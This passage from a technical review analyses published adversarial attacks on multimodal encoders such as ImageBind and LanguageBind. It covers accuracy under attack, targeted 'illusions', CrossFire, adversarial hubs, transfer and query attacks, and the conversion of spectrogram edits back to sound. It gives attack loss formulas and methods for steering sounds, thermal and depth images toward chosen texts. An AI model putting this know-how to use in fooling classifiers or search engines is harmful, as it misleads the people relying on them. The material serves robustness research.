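At 8/255, no encoder gets more than 15 of the 1,000 sounds right. Random guessing among 50 classes would get about 20. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attack specifically pushes the encoder away from the right answer.

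Some of the clean accuracies differ considerably from those in the encoders' own papers. ImageBind scores 80.0% on thermal images and 57.1% on sounds here, while Girdhar and colleagues reported 63.4% and 66.9%. LanguageBind's thermal score is about seven points lower than in its own paper. The wording of the class texts, the image cropping and the choice of test inputs could all produce such differences. These choices also affect the gap between the right and wrong anchors, so the accuracies under attack probably depend on them too.

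### Are sounds more fragile than photographs?

Liao and colleagues claim that sounds and point clouds are especially vulnerable, citing UniBind's results at 2/255. The model lost 89.09% of its accuracy on sounds, 100% on point clouds and 78.13% on thermal images, compared with 95.11% on photographs and 51.01% on video. It therefore lost a larger share of its accuracy on photographs than on sounds or thermal images.

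The 78.13% loss given for UniBind's thermal encoder also belongs to a different encoder, as it matches ImageBind's fall from 80.0% to 17.5%. UniBind's thermal accuracy fell from 72.9% to 8.9%, a relative loss of 88%. That is larger than 78.13%, but still smaller than the photograph encoder's loss.

The other two encoders show the same order. Accuracy on sounds falls by 88% or 89% of its clean value in all three, while accuracy on photographs falls by 91% to 98% across both photograph datasets. In percentage points, LanguageBind loses more on sounds (84 points) than on ImageNet photographs (68), but only because its clean accuracy on sounds is so high (94.7%). UniBind and ImageBind lose more on photographs by either measure.

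This does not show that sounds are harder to attack, because the tests differ in the number of classes. An ESC-50 clip has 49 wrong anchors and an ImageNet-1K photograph has 999, so the nearest wrong anchor will usually be closer to the photograph than to the clip. A fair comparison would attack photographs from 50 classes that are about as distinct from one another as the sounds.

Point clouds are the clear exception. ModelNet40 has only 40 classes, yet an attack with a budget of 2/255 cut UniBind's accuracy on it from 71.8% to zero. If objects are scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, that budget moves each coordinate of a chair with a radius of half a metre by at most 4 millimetres.

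By contrast, UniBind's accuracy on event-camera recordings fell by about half, from 12.7% to 6.2%, even though N-ImageNet has 1,000 classes. This may overstate the encoder's robustness, because it recognised only about one recording in eight to begin with, and those were probably the easiest ones, with the widest gaps. Video has no fixed place in the ranking because its results depend so strongly on the encoder. At 2/255, UniBind loses 51% of its accuracy on MSR-VTT and LanguageBind loses 99%. Whether an input is visual therefore predicts little about how far accuracy falls.

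Liao and colleagues also published the average cosine similarity between UniBind's embeddings and the anchor of the correct class, which gives some idea of how the attacks work on each kind of input.

| Input | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 0.280 | 0.122 | 0.085 | 0.050 |
| Point clouds | 0.225 | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 0.283 | 0.265 | 0.263 | 0.261 |
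| Thermal images | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.138 |

Attacks move sounds far from their correct anchors, but at 8/255 they move thermal images closer to theirs. UniBind still labels only 2 in 1,000 of these thermal images correctly, so the cosine with the wrong anchor must have risen even more. Zhang and colleagues' results for ImageBind had suggested that attacks on thermal images raise both cosines, and the published averages confirm this for UniBind.

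The commentary in Liao and colleagues' appendix does not always match the numbers. For example, they describe LanguageBind's performance on sounds as "remaining stable under high perturbations", although its average recall (the share of each class that the encoder gets right) drops from 94.31% to 0.72%.

### A second measurement of LanguageBind

In September 2025, Lu published another set of results for LanguageBind, as the undefended baseline for RLBind. Lu used only APGD, the first component of AutoAttack, with perturbations up to 4/255. Clean accuracy differs by at most 1.4 points between the two studies, so the accuracies under attack are worth comparing. The AutoAttack columns come from Liao and colleagues.

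| Input | AutoAttack, 2/255 | APGD alone, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | APGD alone, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7.0 | 9.12 | 1.6 | 2.84 |
| Video | 0.6 | 1.21 | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| Thermal images | 21.3 | 23.86 | 18.3 | 21.22 |
| Sounds | 10.9 | 19.45 | 4.1 | 14.25 |

Accuracy is higher under APGD alone than under AutoAttack in all eight comparisons, as expected, because AutoAttack adds other attacks to APGD. The difference is at most three percentage points for photographs, video and thermal images. For sounds it is about nine points at 2/255 and ten at 4/255, where Lu's figure is 3.5 times that of Liao and colleagues.

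One possible reason is that APGD gets stuck on many sounds that another method can make the model misclassify. The usual version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the right class's share, as in the barking clip example. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces errors in the gradient of this loss to rounding and underflow (numbers too small for the computer to represent).

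Suppose an encoder divides its cosines by a temperature of 0.01, and the right anchor leads its only rival by 0.2. The rival's share of the probability is then about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 60 billionths apart, so the computer rounds the right class's share to exactly 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the right class's score is that share minus 1, so it becomes zero. The gradient loses the part that would push the input away from its own anchor, and the attack can use only the rest.

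*Theoretical Analysis* rescales the scores by a factor chosen to keep these errors small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three benchmarks of small images, the rescaled loss produced stronger attacks than either plain cross-entropy or DLR. AutoAttack includes DLR, which is insensitive to the scale of the scores, so AutoAttack should be less affected by this problem than a cross-entropy attack alone. That could explain the difference on sounds, if the encoder was confident enough about them. But Lu does not state which loss the test attack used, and neither study reports the temperature, so this explanation is a guess.

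The test data may account for some of the difference. Lu used 80% of the 2,000 ESC-50 clips for training and 20% for testing, so the test set should have 400 clips and every accuracy measured on it should be a multiple of 0.25%. The baseline's 94.75% and 14.25% fit this, but 19.45% does not, so either Lu ran the baseline on more clips or the figure is wrong. Random variation in the choice of clips is too small to explain the whole difference. The margin is about four points either way for an accuracy near 19% on 400 clips, and about two for an accuracy near 11% on the 1,000 clips that Liao and colleagues used.

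The two studies may also have applied the same nominal budget at different points. An attacker can alter the spectrogram before or after the program normalises it, and the same budget allows a different amount of change in each case. Given these uncertainties, the lower figures are the better estimate of how many sounds the encoder still identifies correctly, because they come from the broader attack.

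### The thermal plateau

ImageBind's thermal accuracy drops from 80.0% to 17.5% at a budget of 2/255, but only another 2.1 points at 8/255. Of the thermal images still classified correctly at 2/255, 88% are also classified correctly at 8/255, compared with 17% of the sounds. LanguageBind's thermal results show a similar pattern, with a corresponding figure of 76%. Lu's thermal accuracy also changes little when the budget doubles, falling from 23.86% to 21.22%.

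Taken at face value, these results divide the thermal images into two groups. About five in eight have a critical budget below 2/255, about one in seven have one above 8/255, and hardly any lie between. The plateau must end at some larger budget, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace a picture of a pedestrian with a picture of an empty street. The sudden plateau could mean that some images are much more robust than the rest, or that the attack fails on them for a reason that a larger budget does not fix.

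Liao and colleagues' precision and recall figures for LanguageBind at 8/255 suggest that the images that survive all come from one class. Recall is the share of a class's images that the encoder labels correctly, and precision is the share of the images with a given label that belong to that class. The published precision is 11.98% and the recall is 16.67%. The accuracy of 16.2% means that 162 of the 1,000 images survive. If both published values are averages over the two classes, and all 162 survivors come from a single class of n images, the average recall is 162/(2n), which equals 16.67% when n is 486. The 514 images in the other class all receive the survivors' label, so the precision for that label is 162/(162 + 514), or 23.96%. The other label has a precision of zero, so the average precision is 11.98%, which matches the published value.

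The same calculation fits LanguageBind's figures at 2/255 and 4/255 to the last decimal, and the clean figures also fit these class sizes. The table gives the resulting number of correctly labelled images.

| Thermal class | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class (514 images) | 463 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller class (486 images) | 340 | 213 | 183 | 162 |

LanguageBind's thermal encoder misclassifies every image in one class at the smallest budget, so all its remaining accuracy comes from the other. ImageBind's figures at 8/255 also imply that every image still classified correctly belongs to the smaller class, which has 154 of the 486 images. The classes are "person" and "background", but these figures don't show which is larger. An average accuracy of 16% therefore doesn't distinguish between an attack that hides every pedestrian, if the larger class is "person",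 and one that causes a false alarm on every image of empty street, if it is "background".

UniBind shows the opposite pattern. Its precision and recall at 2/255 are consistent with 84 images from the larger class and 5 from the smaller one still being classified correctly. Which class is more robust therefore depends on the encoder and its anchors, not on the thermal images. At 8/255, UniBind classifies only 2 images correctly, so the two attacks that left ImageBind with 15.4% accuracy removed nearly all of UniBind's thermal accuracy.

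Those two attacks were APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and Square. Because LLVIP has only two classes, Liao and colleagues left out the DLR and FAB attacks, which they class as targeted. The omission matters less with a single wrong class, because targeted and untargeted attacks then have the same goal and the cross-entropy loss already tracks the gap that the attacker needs to reduce. DLR could not have run in its standard form, but FAB could have, and its different search method might have helped where APGD gets stuck.

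The results on sounds give some idea of how much the choice of attacks can matter. In Lu's test with APGD alone, accuracy on sounds fell by about a quarter when the budget doubled, from 19.45% to 14.25%. Under all four attacks, it fell by more than 60%, from 10.9% to 4.1%. The apparent start of a plateau in the first test mostly disappears in the second. Thermal images had no comparable check, because the only attack added to APGD was Square, which uses no gradients.

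Zhang and colleagues' results are more direct evidence that the plateau comes from the attack. When they pushed ImageBind's thermal images towards a chosen text, 13% kept the right label at 4/255, close to the 16.3% in the untargeted test, but none of the 100 images did at 8/255. If 15.4% of thermal images could really withstand that budget, about 15 of the 100 should have kept the right label. Their attack only raises the similarity to the wrong label, which should be less efficient than reducing the gap directly. It still did better, perhaps because it ran for more steps. It used up to 7,500, while Liao and colleagues do not report how many steps APGD took.

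The two tests of ImageBind also differ in other ways. Without an attack, the encoder labelled 68% of Zhang and colleagues' images correctly and 80.0% of Liao and colleagues', so the images or the class texts differed. The smaller sample may also have contained fewer difficult images. These differences make it hard to say exactly how far accuracy should have fallen, but they would have to be very large to explain the gap between 15% and zero.

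Rounding errors like those described for sounds probably aren't the cause here. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the right label led by an average of only 0.022 in cosine similarity. At ImageBind's thermal temperature of 0.1, that lead gives the right class a probability of about 55%, and even at 0.01 the probability would be about 90%, so the gradient of the loss is far from zero in either case. Some images have larger leads, but the cosines are so small that few leads could come near the 0.2 in the earlier example.

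The plateau therefore looks mostly like a limit of the attack, and the 15% to 17% is best read as an upper bound. Rerunning APGD on the surviving images with more steps and several random starting points would test this, as would starting it from images that a targeted attack has already altered. Testing budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 would also help. If accuracy still did not fall, the attack would clearly be at fault, since a large enough budget allows it to replace the original image.

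UniBind's video results level off too, from 17.0% to 13.7% on MSR-VTT and from 20.3% to 12.5% on UCF-101, although all four attacks ran on both datasets. The average cosine with the right anchor hardly changes after 2/255 either. LanguageBind drops to zero on the same datasets, so video is not inherently resistant to these attacks. UniBind's clip processing may block the gradient, so its apparent advantage on video calls for the same caution as the thermal plateau.

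### What the same budget means in decibels, degrees and metres

A budget of 8/255 is about 3.1% of an input's range. Its physical size depends on that range, which neither Liao and colleagues nor Lu reports. The following table assumes a spectrogram covering 80 decibels, a thermal image covering 40 °C and a depth map covering 10 metres, each scaled linearly from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Sound level | Temperature | Distance |
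|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.6 dB | 0.3 °C | 0.08 m |
| 4/255 | 1.3 dB | 0.6 °C | 0.16 m |
| 8/255 | 2.5 dB | 1.3 °C | 0.31 m |

Decibels are logarithmic, so a change of 2.5 dB multiplies or divides the energy in a spectrogram cell by almost 1.8. The energy in a loud cell therefore changes much more than in a quiet one. In a thermal image, the temperature change is the same everywhere, but its size depends on the camera's settings. If the camera adapts its range to a scene that spans 10 °C, a change of 8/255 equals only 0.3 °C.

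A depth error of 0.31 metres is large at close range. An object 2.5 metres away could appear anywhere between about 2.2 and 2.8 metres, and neighbouring pixels on the same flat surface could move in opposite directions. With LanguageBind's depth script, the size of the error also depends on the maximum distance setting. If the user leaves it unset and the farthest point in the room is 4 metres away, 8/255 corresponds to about 0.13 metres.

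ImageBind takes disparity as its depth input, so the same perturbation budget allows larger distance errors for surfaces farther away. Suppose disparity is 1 divided by the distance in metres. For a surface 1 metre away, a change of 8/255 shifts the apparent distance by about 3 centimetres. At 5 metres the disparity is 0.2, and the attacker can lower it to about 0.169 or raise it to about 0.231, which makes the surface appear 5.9 or 4.3 metres away. The same change in disparity thus causes an error about 25 times larger at 5 metres than at 1 metre, or more if the attacker makes the surface recede.

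The size of a perturbation also depends on whether it is added before or after normalisation, in which many encoders subtract a mean from the input values and divide by a standard deviation. CLIP's standard deviations for colour images are about 0.27, so a change of 8/255 made after normalisation corresponds to only about 2/255 on the original scale. Two studies that both report ε = 8/255 could therefore be using perturbations that differ in size by a factor of almost four.

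Finally, the number of values the attacker can change differs between sounds and photographs, as it does between thermal images and photographs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, almost six times as many as the roughly 26,000 in ImageBind's spectrogram of a two-second clip. Even if the slopes were equally steep, this difference alone could make photographs look more fragile.

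For these reasons, comparing the rows for a single encoder at the same ε does not show which sensor is easiest to fool in practice. Comparisons within one modality are more reliable if the studies preprocess the input in the same way. To compare sensors, one could base each perturbation budget on the sensor's measurement error, such as a thermal camera's temperature noise or the usual error of a depth measurement, or on how large a change can be before people notice it.

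Tests of depth encoders most need such a physical budget, but neither Liao and colleagues nor Lu attacked one of these encoders. Researchers could start with LanguageBind's depth encoder and the NYU-D scenes. The ten room types are enough classes to run all four AutoAttack methods, and the script's 10-metre cap would let researchers state the budget in centimetres. At 2/255, the depth encoder would probably fall far below its clean accuracy of 65.1%. Like the thermal encoder, it is a slightly adjusted copy of an image encoder, and LanguageBind loses 91% of its accuracy on photographs and at least 73% on thermal images at that budget. However, the same budget would let the attacker move every point in a depth scene by up to 8 centimetres.

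## Targeted tests: making a sound or thermal image match a chosen text

A targeted attack has to make an input match one chosen text more closely than any other, even if that text has nothing to do with the input. With white-box access, researchers have done this for almost every sound they tried and for every thermal image, though the thermal tests used only two labels. The evidence is more limited for attackers who don't have the encoder's weights or don't know the exact wording of the target text.

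### How to make an adversarial illusion

To make an adversarial illusion, Zhang and colleagues encode the chosen text once as a vector t, then run PGD for 7,500 rounds to minimise

$$L(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

where x is the original recording or image, f is its encoder and δ is the change made so far. If L reached zero, the embedding of the altered input would point in exactly the same direction as the text's.

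ImageBind and AudioCLIP use dot products in training, but Zhang and colleagues chose cosine similarity for their attack loss because ImageBind scales its sound and text embeddings differently. The loss doesn't include competing texts, so the attacker doesn't need a list of classes. An attacker who had the list could probably succeed with a smaller perturbation limit.

The attacker can ignore the downstream task because the program works only from the encoder's output. The target can belong to a modality the program doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that turns pictures into spoken descriptions. Its users can't enter text, but an attacker can still choose a sentence and give the tool a picture aligned with it.

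Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random inputs from each of four datasets: ImageNet for photographs, AudioSet for sounds with class labels, AudioCaps for sounds with captions, and LLVIP for thermal images. They shuffled the texts so that each input received a random target, which kept them from choosing easy pairs such as a dog and a wolf. An attack succeeded if the target text ranked first. With 100 inputs, a success rate of 67% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

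### Sounds

The table shows the results for the three smallest audio budgets. In the classification test, the target is an AudioSet label. In the retrieval test, it is an AudioCaps caption that a search using the sound must return from among the other captions. The last column is calculated from the published averages, as explained below.

| Encoder and test | Budget | Target ranks first | Cosine with target | Rise in standard deviations |
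|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, classification | 0.005 | 13% | 0.11 | 2 |
| ImageBind, classification | 0.01 | 67% | 0.28 | 5 |
| ImageBind, classification | 0.05 | 100% | 0.78 | 15 |
| AudioCLIP, classification | 0.005 | 93% | 0.34 | 10 |
| AudioCLIP, classification | 0.01 | 98% | 0.36 | 10 |
| AudioCLIP, classification | 0.05 | 99% | 0.40 | 12 |
| ImageBind, retrieval | 0.005 | 1% | 0.13 | 1 |
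| ImageBind, retrieval | 0.01 | 48% | 0.33 | 4 |
| ImageBind, retrieval | 0.05 | 99% | 0.86 | 12 |
| AudioCLIP, retrieval | 0.005 | 90% | 0.41 | 11 |
| AudioCLIP, retrieval | 0.01 | 95% | 0.44 | 12 |
| AudioCLIP, retrieval | 0.05 | 99% | 0.47 | 13 |

At a budget of 0.05, altered sounds match a random text far more reliably than unaltered sounds match their correct label or caption. Without an attack, ImageBind ranked the correct label first for only 23% of the AudioSet sounds and the correct caption first for 13% of the AudioCaps sounds.

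An attack can succeed without a high cosine between the sound and the target text, because the target only has to score higher than the other texts. AudioCLIP's average cosine with the target never rises above 0.49, even at a budget of 0.5, while ImageBind's exceeds 0.9. But the target was AudioCLIP's top match for 93% of sounds at an average cosine of 0.34, a level at which about half the retrieval attacks on ImageBind still failed. The spread of cosines between unaltered sounds and random texts gives an estimate of how high the other texts score by chance. Its standard deviation is about 0.03 for AudioCLIP, and 0.05 (labels) or 0.07 (captions) for ImageBind.

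The last column divides the rise in the target's cosine by this spread. Rises of four or five standard deviations correspond to success rates of 48% and 67%, and every rise of ten or more corresponds to at least 90%. Dividing by the spread puts the two encoders on roughly the same scale, although rounding in the published figures could shift AudioCLIP's values by about a sixth. The budgets are still not comparable, because they apply to the waveform for AudioCLIP and to the spectrogram for ImageBind.

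### Thermal images

The thermal test described earlier was targeted only in a formal sense, because LLVIP has two labels and the target was always the wrong one. The attack succeeded on 39% of images at 1/255, 87% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, but these figures include images that the encoder already mislabelled. Before the attack, it labelled 68 images correctly and 32 incorrectly. If those 32 all stayed wrong, the attack flipped 7 of the 68 (10%) at 1/255, 55 (81%) at 4/255 and all of them at 8/255.

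The attack could probably also match a thermal image to a freely chosen sentence. At 8/255, the average cosine with the wrong label rises by 0.23. That is more than 11 times the standard deviation before the attack (0.02), and nearly all the attacks on sounds succeeded at that level. But the standard deviation comes from just two labels, and a long list of sentences could include closer matches to the image.

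Zhang and colleagues tried a free-form sentence, "A criminal with a gun", as the target for pictures from a thermal camera. They encoded the pictures with ImageBind's encoder for colour images, so the test doesn't measure how vulnerable the thermal encoder is. They chose the colour encoder because they wanted to pass the embeddings to PandaGPT, a chatbot built on ImageBind that handles thermal embeddings poorly. They asked PandaGPT what was in each picture, then used GPT-4o to check whether the answer described anything unsafe. At a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o flagged the answers for 68% of the altered pictures and none of the originals. (The paper's text gives 64%, but its table and the slides from their talk give 68%.) This success criterion is looser than the target, since a description of a house fire would also count as unsafe.

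### Search engines and unknown queries

In the retrieval test above, the attacker knew the exact caption, but someone who uploads a doctored recording to a sound library usually doesn't know what users will type. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. In one example, an altered picture ranks first for "A photo of an elephant" but drops far down the list for "A walking elephant".

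For sounds, at a budget of 0.01, illusions aimed at a single text still put 100% of sounds into the target class when the class text was worded differently. When the target was a search query that the attacker knew only roughly, the success rate was 0.26%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that texts for the same class lie close together while queries about the same subject are more scattered, so an illusion close to one query can be far from another.

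Their own method, Proxy Targeted Attack, aims at many plausible texts at once. It replaces the single cosine in the loss with an average over N texts:

$$L(\delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, t_j\big)$$

For vectors of length one, the average of the cosines equals the dot product with the average of the t_j, so the attack aims for the middle of the cluster. With 50 texts per target in the main retrieval experiments, the attacker doesn't need to guess the query, only its subject. This raised the success rate for sounds in retrieval from 0.26% to 65%. (A second term in the loss keeps the embedding close to those of ordinary inputs, to avoid detection.)

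An attacker can also target the average of unrelated queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), who include some of the researchers behind the illusions paper, tried this in a follow-up, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and aligned one recording with the average. They call the altered recording an adversarial hub. In a library of 816 AudioCaps clips, a single hub with a budget of 0.05 ranked first for 52% of text queries with ImageBind and 58% with AudioCLIP. It ranked in the top ten for 81% and 86%, respectively.

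The modality gap described earlier lets one recording be the best match for hundreds of unrelated captions. In ImageBind, two random captions of photographs have an average cosine of 0.219, because all texts share a region of the space. The average of many caption vectors therefore has a squared length of about 0.219. Its length and its average cosine with the individual captions are both about 0.47, close to the cosine of 0.454 that Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured. Photographs average only 0.311 with their own captions. A photograph aligned with the average caption vector reached 0.392, so it matches the typical query better than the photograph the query describes.

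Even without a hub, the search engine in the audio test performed poorly. It ranked the right clip first for only 10.6% of queries with ImageBind and 6.2% with AudioCLIP, so the hub had few strong matches to outrank. It would be harder for a hub to outrank the other clips if the encoder matched sounds to captions more closely.

### CrossFire and generated output

Some programs generate a picture or text from an embedding. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues fed illusions made at 16/255 to BindDiffusion, an image generator that accepts ImageBind embeddings. An image classifier gave the target label to 64% of the generated pictures and had the target among its top five labels for 92%. For sounds, the paper shows only examples of generated pictures and texts.

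Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, measured the effect on sounds and proposed a different attack, CrossFire. It first converts the target text into the same modality as the input. Stable Diffusion turns "A huge tiger" into a picture, and Stable Audio turns "A tiger is barking" into a sound. The attack then minimises the squared distance between the normalised embeddings of the altered input and the generated one. For vectors a and b of length one,

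$$\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so this is the same objective as before, up to a factor of two. Only the target differs.

Dou and colleagues altered 100 AudioCaps clips and passed the clips' ImageBind embeddings to BindDiffusion and PandaGPT. A picture counted as a success if a classifier chose "A tiger" from a list of ten animals, and a text counted if it contained the word "tiger". The table gives the success rates in percent. "Illusion" is Zhang and colleagues' attack, as Dou and colleagues ran it.

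| Budget | Illusion: pictures | Illusion: texts | Illusion: cosine | CrossFire: pictures | CrossFire: texts | CrossFire: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.005 | 12 | 7 | 0.18 | 27 | 19 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 14 | 0.28 | 87 | 76 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 51 | 0.76 | 94 | 86 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 72 | 0.89 | 96 | 89 | 0.98 |

CrossFire does better at every budget, and the results on AudioSet are similar. Dou and colleagues attribute this to CrossFire avoiding the modality gap, partly on the evidence of its higher cosine. But each cosine column measures similarity to that attack's own target, which is a text for the illusion attack and a generated sound or picture for CrossFire. On ImageNet photographs, CrossFire scores 0.42 before it changes any pixels, compared with 0.03 for the illusion attack. Two pictures have similar embeddings from the start because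 the same encoder produces them, so the higher score on photographs is weak evidence about the attack.

The objection is weaker for sounds. The two scores start almost level, at 0.19 and 0.17, but at a budget of 0.01 CrossFire's score rises by 0.54 and the other by only 0.11, so the target sound does seem easier to reach than the target text. Both results at the smallest budget are probably too low, because Dou and colleagues set the step size to 0.01, twice that budget. After the first round, each value can only stay at one edge of its range or jump to the other.

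A more serious problem is that all the clips share one target. At a cosine of 0.97, the 100 recordings have nearly the same embedding, so the generators receive nearly the same vector 100 times. The 94% success rate therefore depends heavily on one artificial sound. If Stable Audio had produced a sound that ImageBind matched to a dog, the attack could have reached the same cosine and failed on almost every clip. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using random targets.

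The choice of generators may also favour CrossFire. BindDiffusion relies on a model trained on CLIP embeddings, and PandaGPT's developers fine-tuned it only on image-text pairs. An embedding that lies among text embeddings is unusual input for PandaGPT, and perhaps for BindDiffusion. The photograph results fit this explanation. At 16/255, the illusions had a cosine of 0.93 with their target text, but only 51% led to a picture of a tiger. CrossFire had a similar cosine of 0.97 with its target picture, but its success rate was 98%.

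The ranking of the two attacks reverses when a program compares the embedding with texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested both on photographs with ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, a third encoder that covers images, text and sound. CrossFire averaged 35% in classification and 0% in retrieval, while illusions aimed directly at text averaged 93% and 46%. An altered photograph that perfectly imitates a tiger picture is only as close to the text as that picture is, which in Dou and colleagues' example is a cosine similarity of 0.29. An illusion can get much closer to the text than any real tiger picture in the collection.

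The comparison did not include CrossFire on sounds, but it would probably be a poor way to fool a sound classifier, because in ImageBind, sounds match their labels even less closely than photographs do. CrossFire suits an attacker who wants to control generated output, and even then the target should be simple. With "A dog is playing ball" as the target for photographs at 16/255, 56% of the generated pictures counted as successes, but only 14% of the generated texts mentioned both the dog and the ball.

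Dou and colleagues also report results for AudioCLIP, but these should not count as independent confirmation. CrossFire's success rates and cosines for pictures on AudioCLIP are identical to those on ImageBind, to two decimals, at all six budgets. Two different networks are unlikely to match this closely, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Attacks without the encoder's weights

Most of the published black-box results for these encoders concern photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether illusions made on one encoder at 16/255 would fool another. Illusions made on OpenCLIP's vision transformer fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP in 1%, while those made on OpenCLIP's ResNet fooled AudioCLIP in 88% and ImageBind in none. Illusions optimised against both OpenCLIP models at once fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP in 90%.

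The perfect transfer to ImageBind is less impressive than it sounds, because ImageBind's image encoder is OpenCLIP's, which Girdhar and colleagues kept frozen, so the attacker practically had the target's weights. The same applies to CrossFire's black-box test, in which Dou and colleagues made the altered photographs on ImageBind and tested them on OpenCLIP. In their talk, Zhang and colleagues gave an average transfer rate of 97.5% over four models, but they had used two of the four, both OpenCLIP models, to make the illusions. The 90% for AudioCLIP applies to a partially trained version that is still close to CLIP, and the illusions did not transfer to the finished model.

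Adversarial hubs show the same pattern. Hubs made from photographs on three encoders were tested on a fourth. When the fourth was ImageBind or OpenCLIP's transformer, the three included its twin, and the hubs ranked first for about 76% of queries. For the other two encoders, the figure was 0.2% or less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, however, found that ordinary illusions with a budget of 8/255 transferred at rates of 25% to 35% between all pairs of encoders, related or not. Such uniform rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier results, and differences in budget, number of rounds and wording of the class texts don't obviously explain the discrepancy.

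Query attacks don't need a related encoder. Zhang and colleagues used them to make ImageBind assign the target label in 98% of cases, with an average of 18,942 queries, and AudioCLIP in 100%, with an average of 4,112. They stopped each search as soon as the label changed, which left ImageBind's average cosine with the target at 0.26, and none of the pictures that BindDiffusion generated from these embeddings got the target label. Using all 100,000 permitted queries raised the cosine to 0.37 and the success rate for generated pictures to 38%. The attacker doesn't need to know the downstream task, but some tasks require a much closer match than others.

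Against Amazon's Titan, the query attack succeeded on 30% of photographs, and the hybrid attack, which starts from illusions made on the OpenCLIP models, succeeded on 42%. Each test used 50 photographs, so the difference is six photographs and may be due to chance. Even the 30% rate shows that keeping Titan's design secret did not protect it.

None of these tests used audio or thermal encoders, and the results may not carry over. Transfer works best between encoders with shared weights, and ImageBind's audio encoder, unlike its image encoder, does not share OpenCLIP's weights. The most likely exception is UniBind, which can use ImageBind's frozen encoders with one extra linear layer on top. A sound or thermal image altered on ImageBind might well work against UniBind too, and testing this would take little compute.

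### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Two papers from July 2026 provide black-box evidence on infrared images. *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that adds a QR-like pattern to an infrared image. A gradient-free search adjusts the pattern, in part by flipping individual squares. The search rewards similarity to the chosen text and penalises similarity to the original content. The paper reports that the pattern reliably steers several CLIP-style encoders to the chosen concept, and that the altered images also mislead captioning and question-answering programs.

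*AirflowAttack* (2026) uses a version of CLIP tuned for infrared images to train a small generator of disturbances that look like turbulent warm air. These disturbances also fool five other CLIP models and six chatbots that accept images. The attack aims to make the answer wrong, not to steer it to a chosen text. Both papers attack CLIP-style models applied to infrared pictures, not separate thermal encoders like ImageBind's, so the results are more relevant to LanguageBind, whose thermal encoder is a lightly adjusted CLIP image encoder.

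Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed a single perturbation that makes Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, produce output the attacker chose. The perturbation works on many recordings and speakers, and the attacker needs access to the audio encoder but not to the language model. This supports the claim that control over the encoder is enough, although Qwen2-Audio passes its encoder's output to a language model and doesn't compare it with text anchors. One of the attacks in *SoundBreak* (2026) also goes through the audio encoder, but it only pushes a recording's embedding away from its original position, so the attacker can't choose where it ends up.

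All of these attacks were on sounds, photographs or infrared images. The loss used for illusions would work unchanged on LanguageBind's depth encoder, since it requires only the encoder's gradient and a text vector. A test could use room names from NYU-D as targets, for instance by making a depth map of a kitchen match "bathroom". Because there are ten room types, this would be a more genuine targeted test than the one on thermal images, which had only two labels.

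## Attacks on sound as a signal

The attacks that made ImageBind match sounds to chosen texts worked by editing spectrograms, but sound files, microphones and loudspeakers carry waveforms. An attacker who can only upload a recording or play it aloud needs a waveform whose spectrogram contains the right changes, and many edited spectrograms correspond to no waveform.

### From a spectrogram back to a sound

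The cells of a spectrogram depend on one another because the windows used to compute them overlap. ImageBind's windows are 400 samples long and start every 160 samples, so each shares 240 samples with the next, and a click normally appears in two or three neighbouring columns. Short windows also blur pitch, so a pure tone raises several neighbouring frequencies together. An attacker who edits the spectrogram directly can raise one cell and lower all the cells around it, a pattern that real sound can rarely produce.

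Some cells in a spectrogram hold the same value for every sound. Kaldi, the speech toolkit that *SoundBreak* used for its spectrograms, by default pads each window to 512 samples and starts the lowest band at 20 Hz. For a recording with 16,000 samples a second, it measures energy at multiples of 31.25 Hz. With 128 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, the fourth band runs from about 63 to 93 Hz and falls between the measurements at 62.5 and 93.75 Hz, so its row never changes. Someone who edits the spectrogram directly can change that row, which may change the encoder's output, but no recording can change the row.

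To turn an edited spectrogram into sound, a program has to undo the logarithm, divide each band's energy among its frequencies, and supply each frequency's phase (its position within its cycle), which the spectrogram does not record. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard method, starts with arbitrary phases and converts the spectrogram to a waveform. It then recomputes the phases from that waveform, restores the wanted energies, and repeats. The final waveform's spectrogram is close to the edited one, but the edit itself may be lost.

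Small edits to a spectrogram are the most likely to be lost when it is converted to sound and back. If the spectrogram stores natural logarithms of energy, a change of 0.005 alters a cell's energy by 0.02 dB, or by 0.2 dB if the program first divided the values by 10. A reconstruction error of half a decibel would mask either change. The success rates on ImageBind therefore apply to an attacker who can give the encoder a spectrogram directly. They don't show how many altered spectrograms would still match the target after conversion to sound and back.

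### Gradients that reach the waveform

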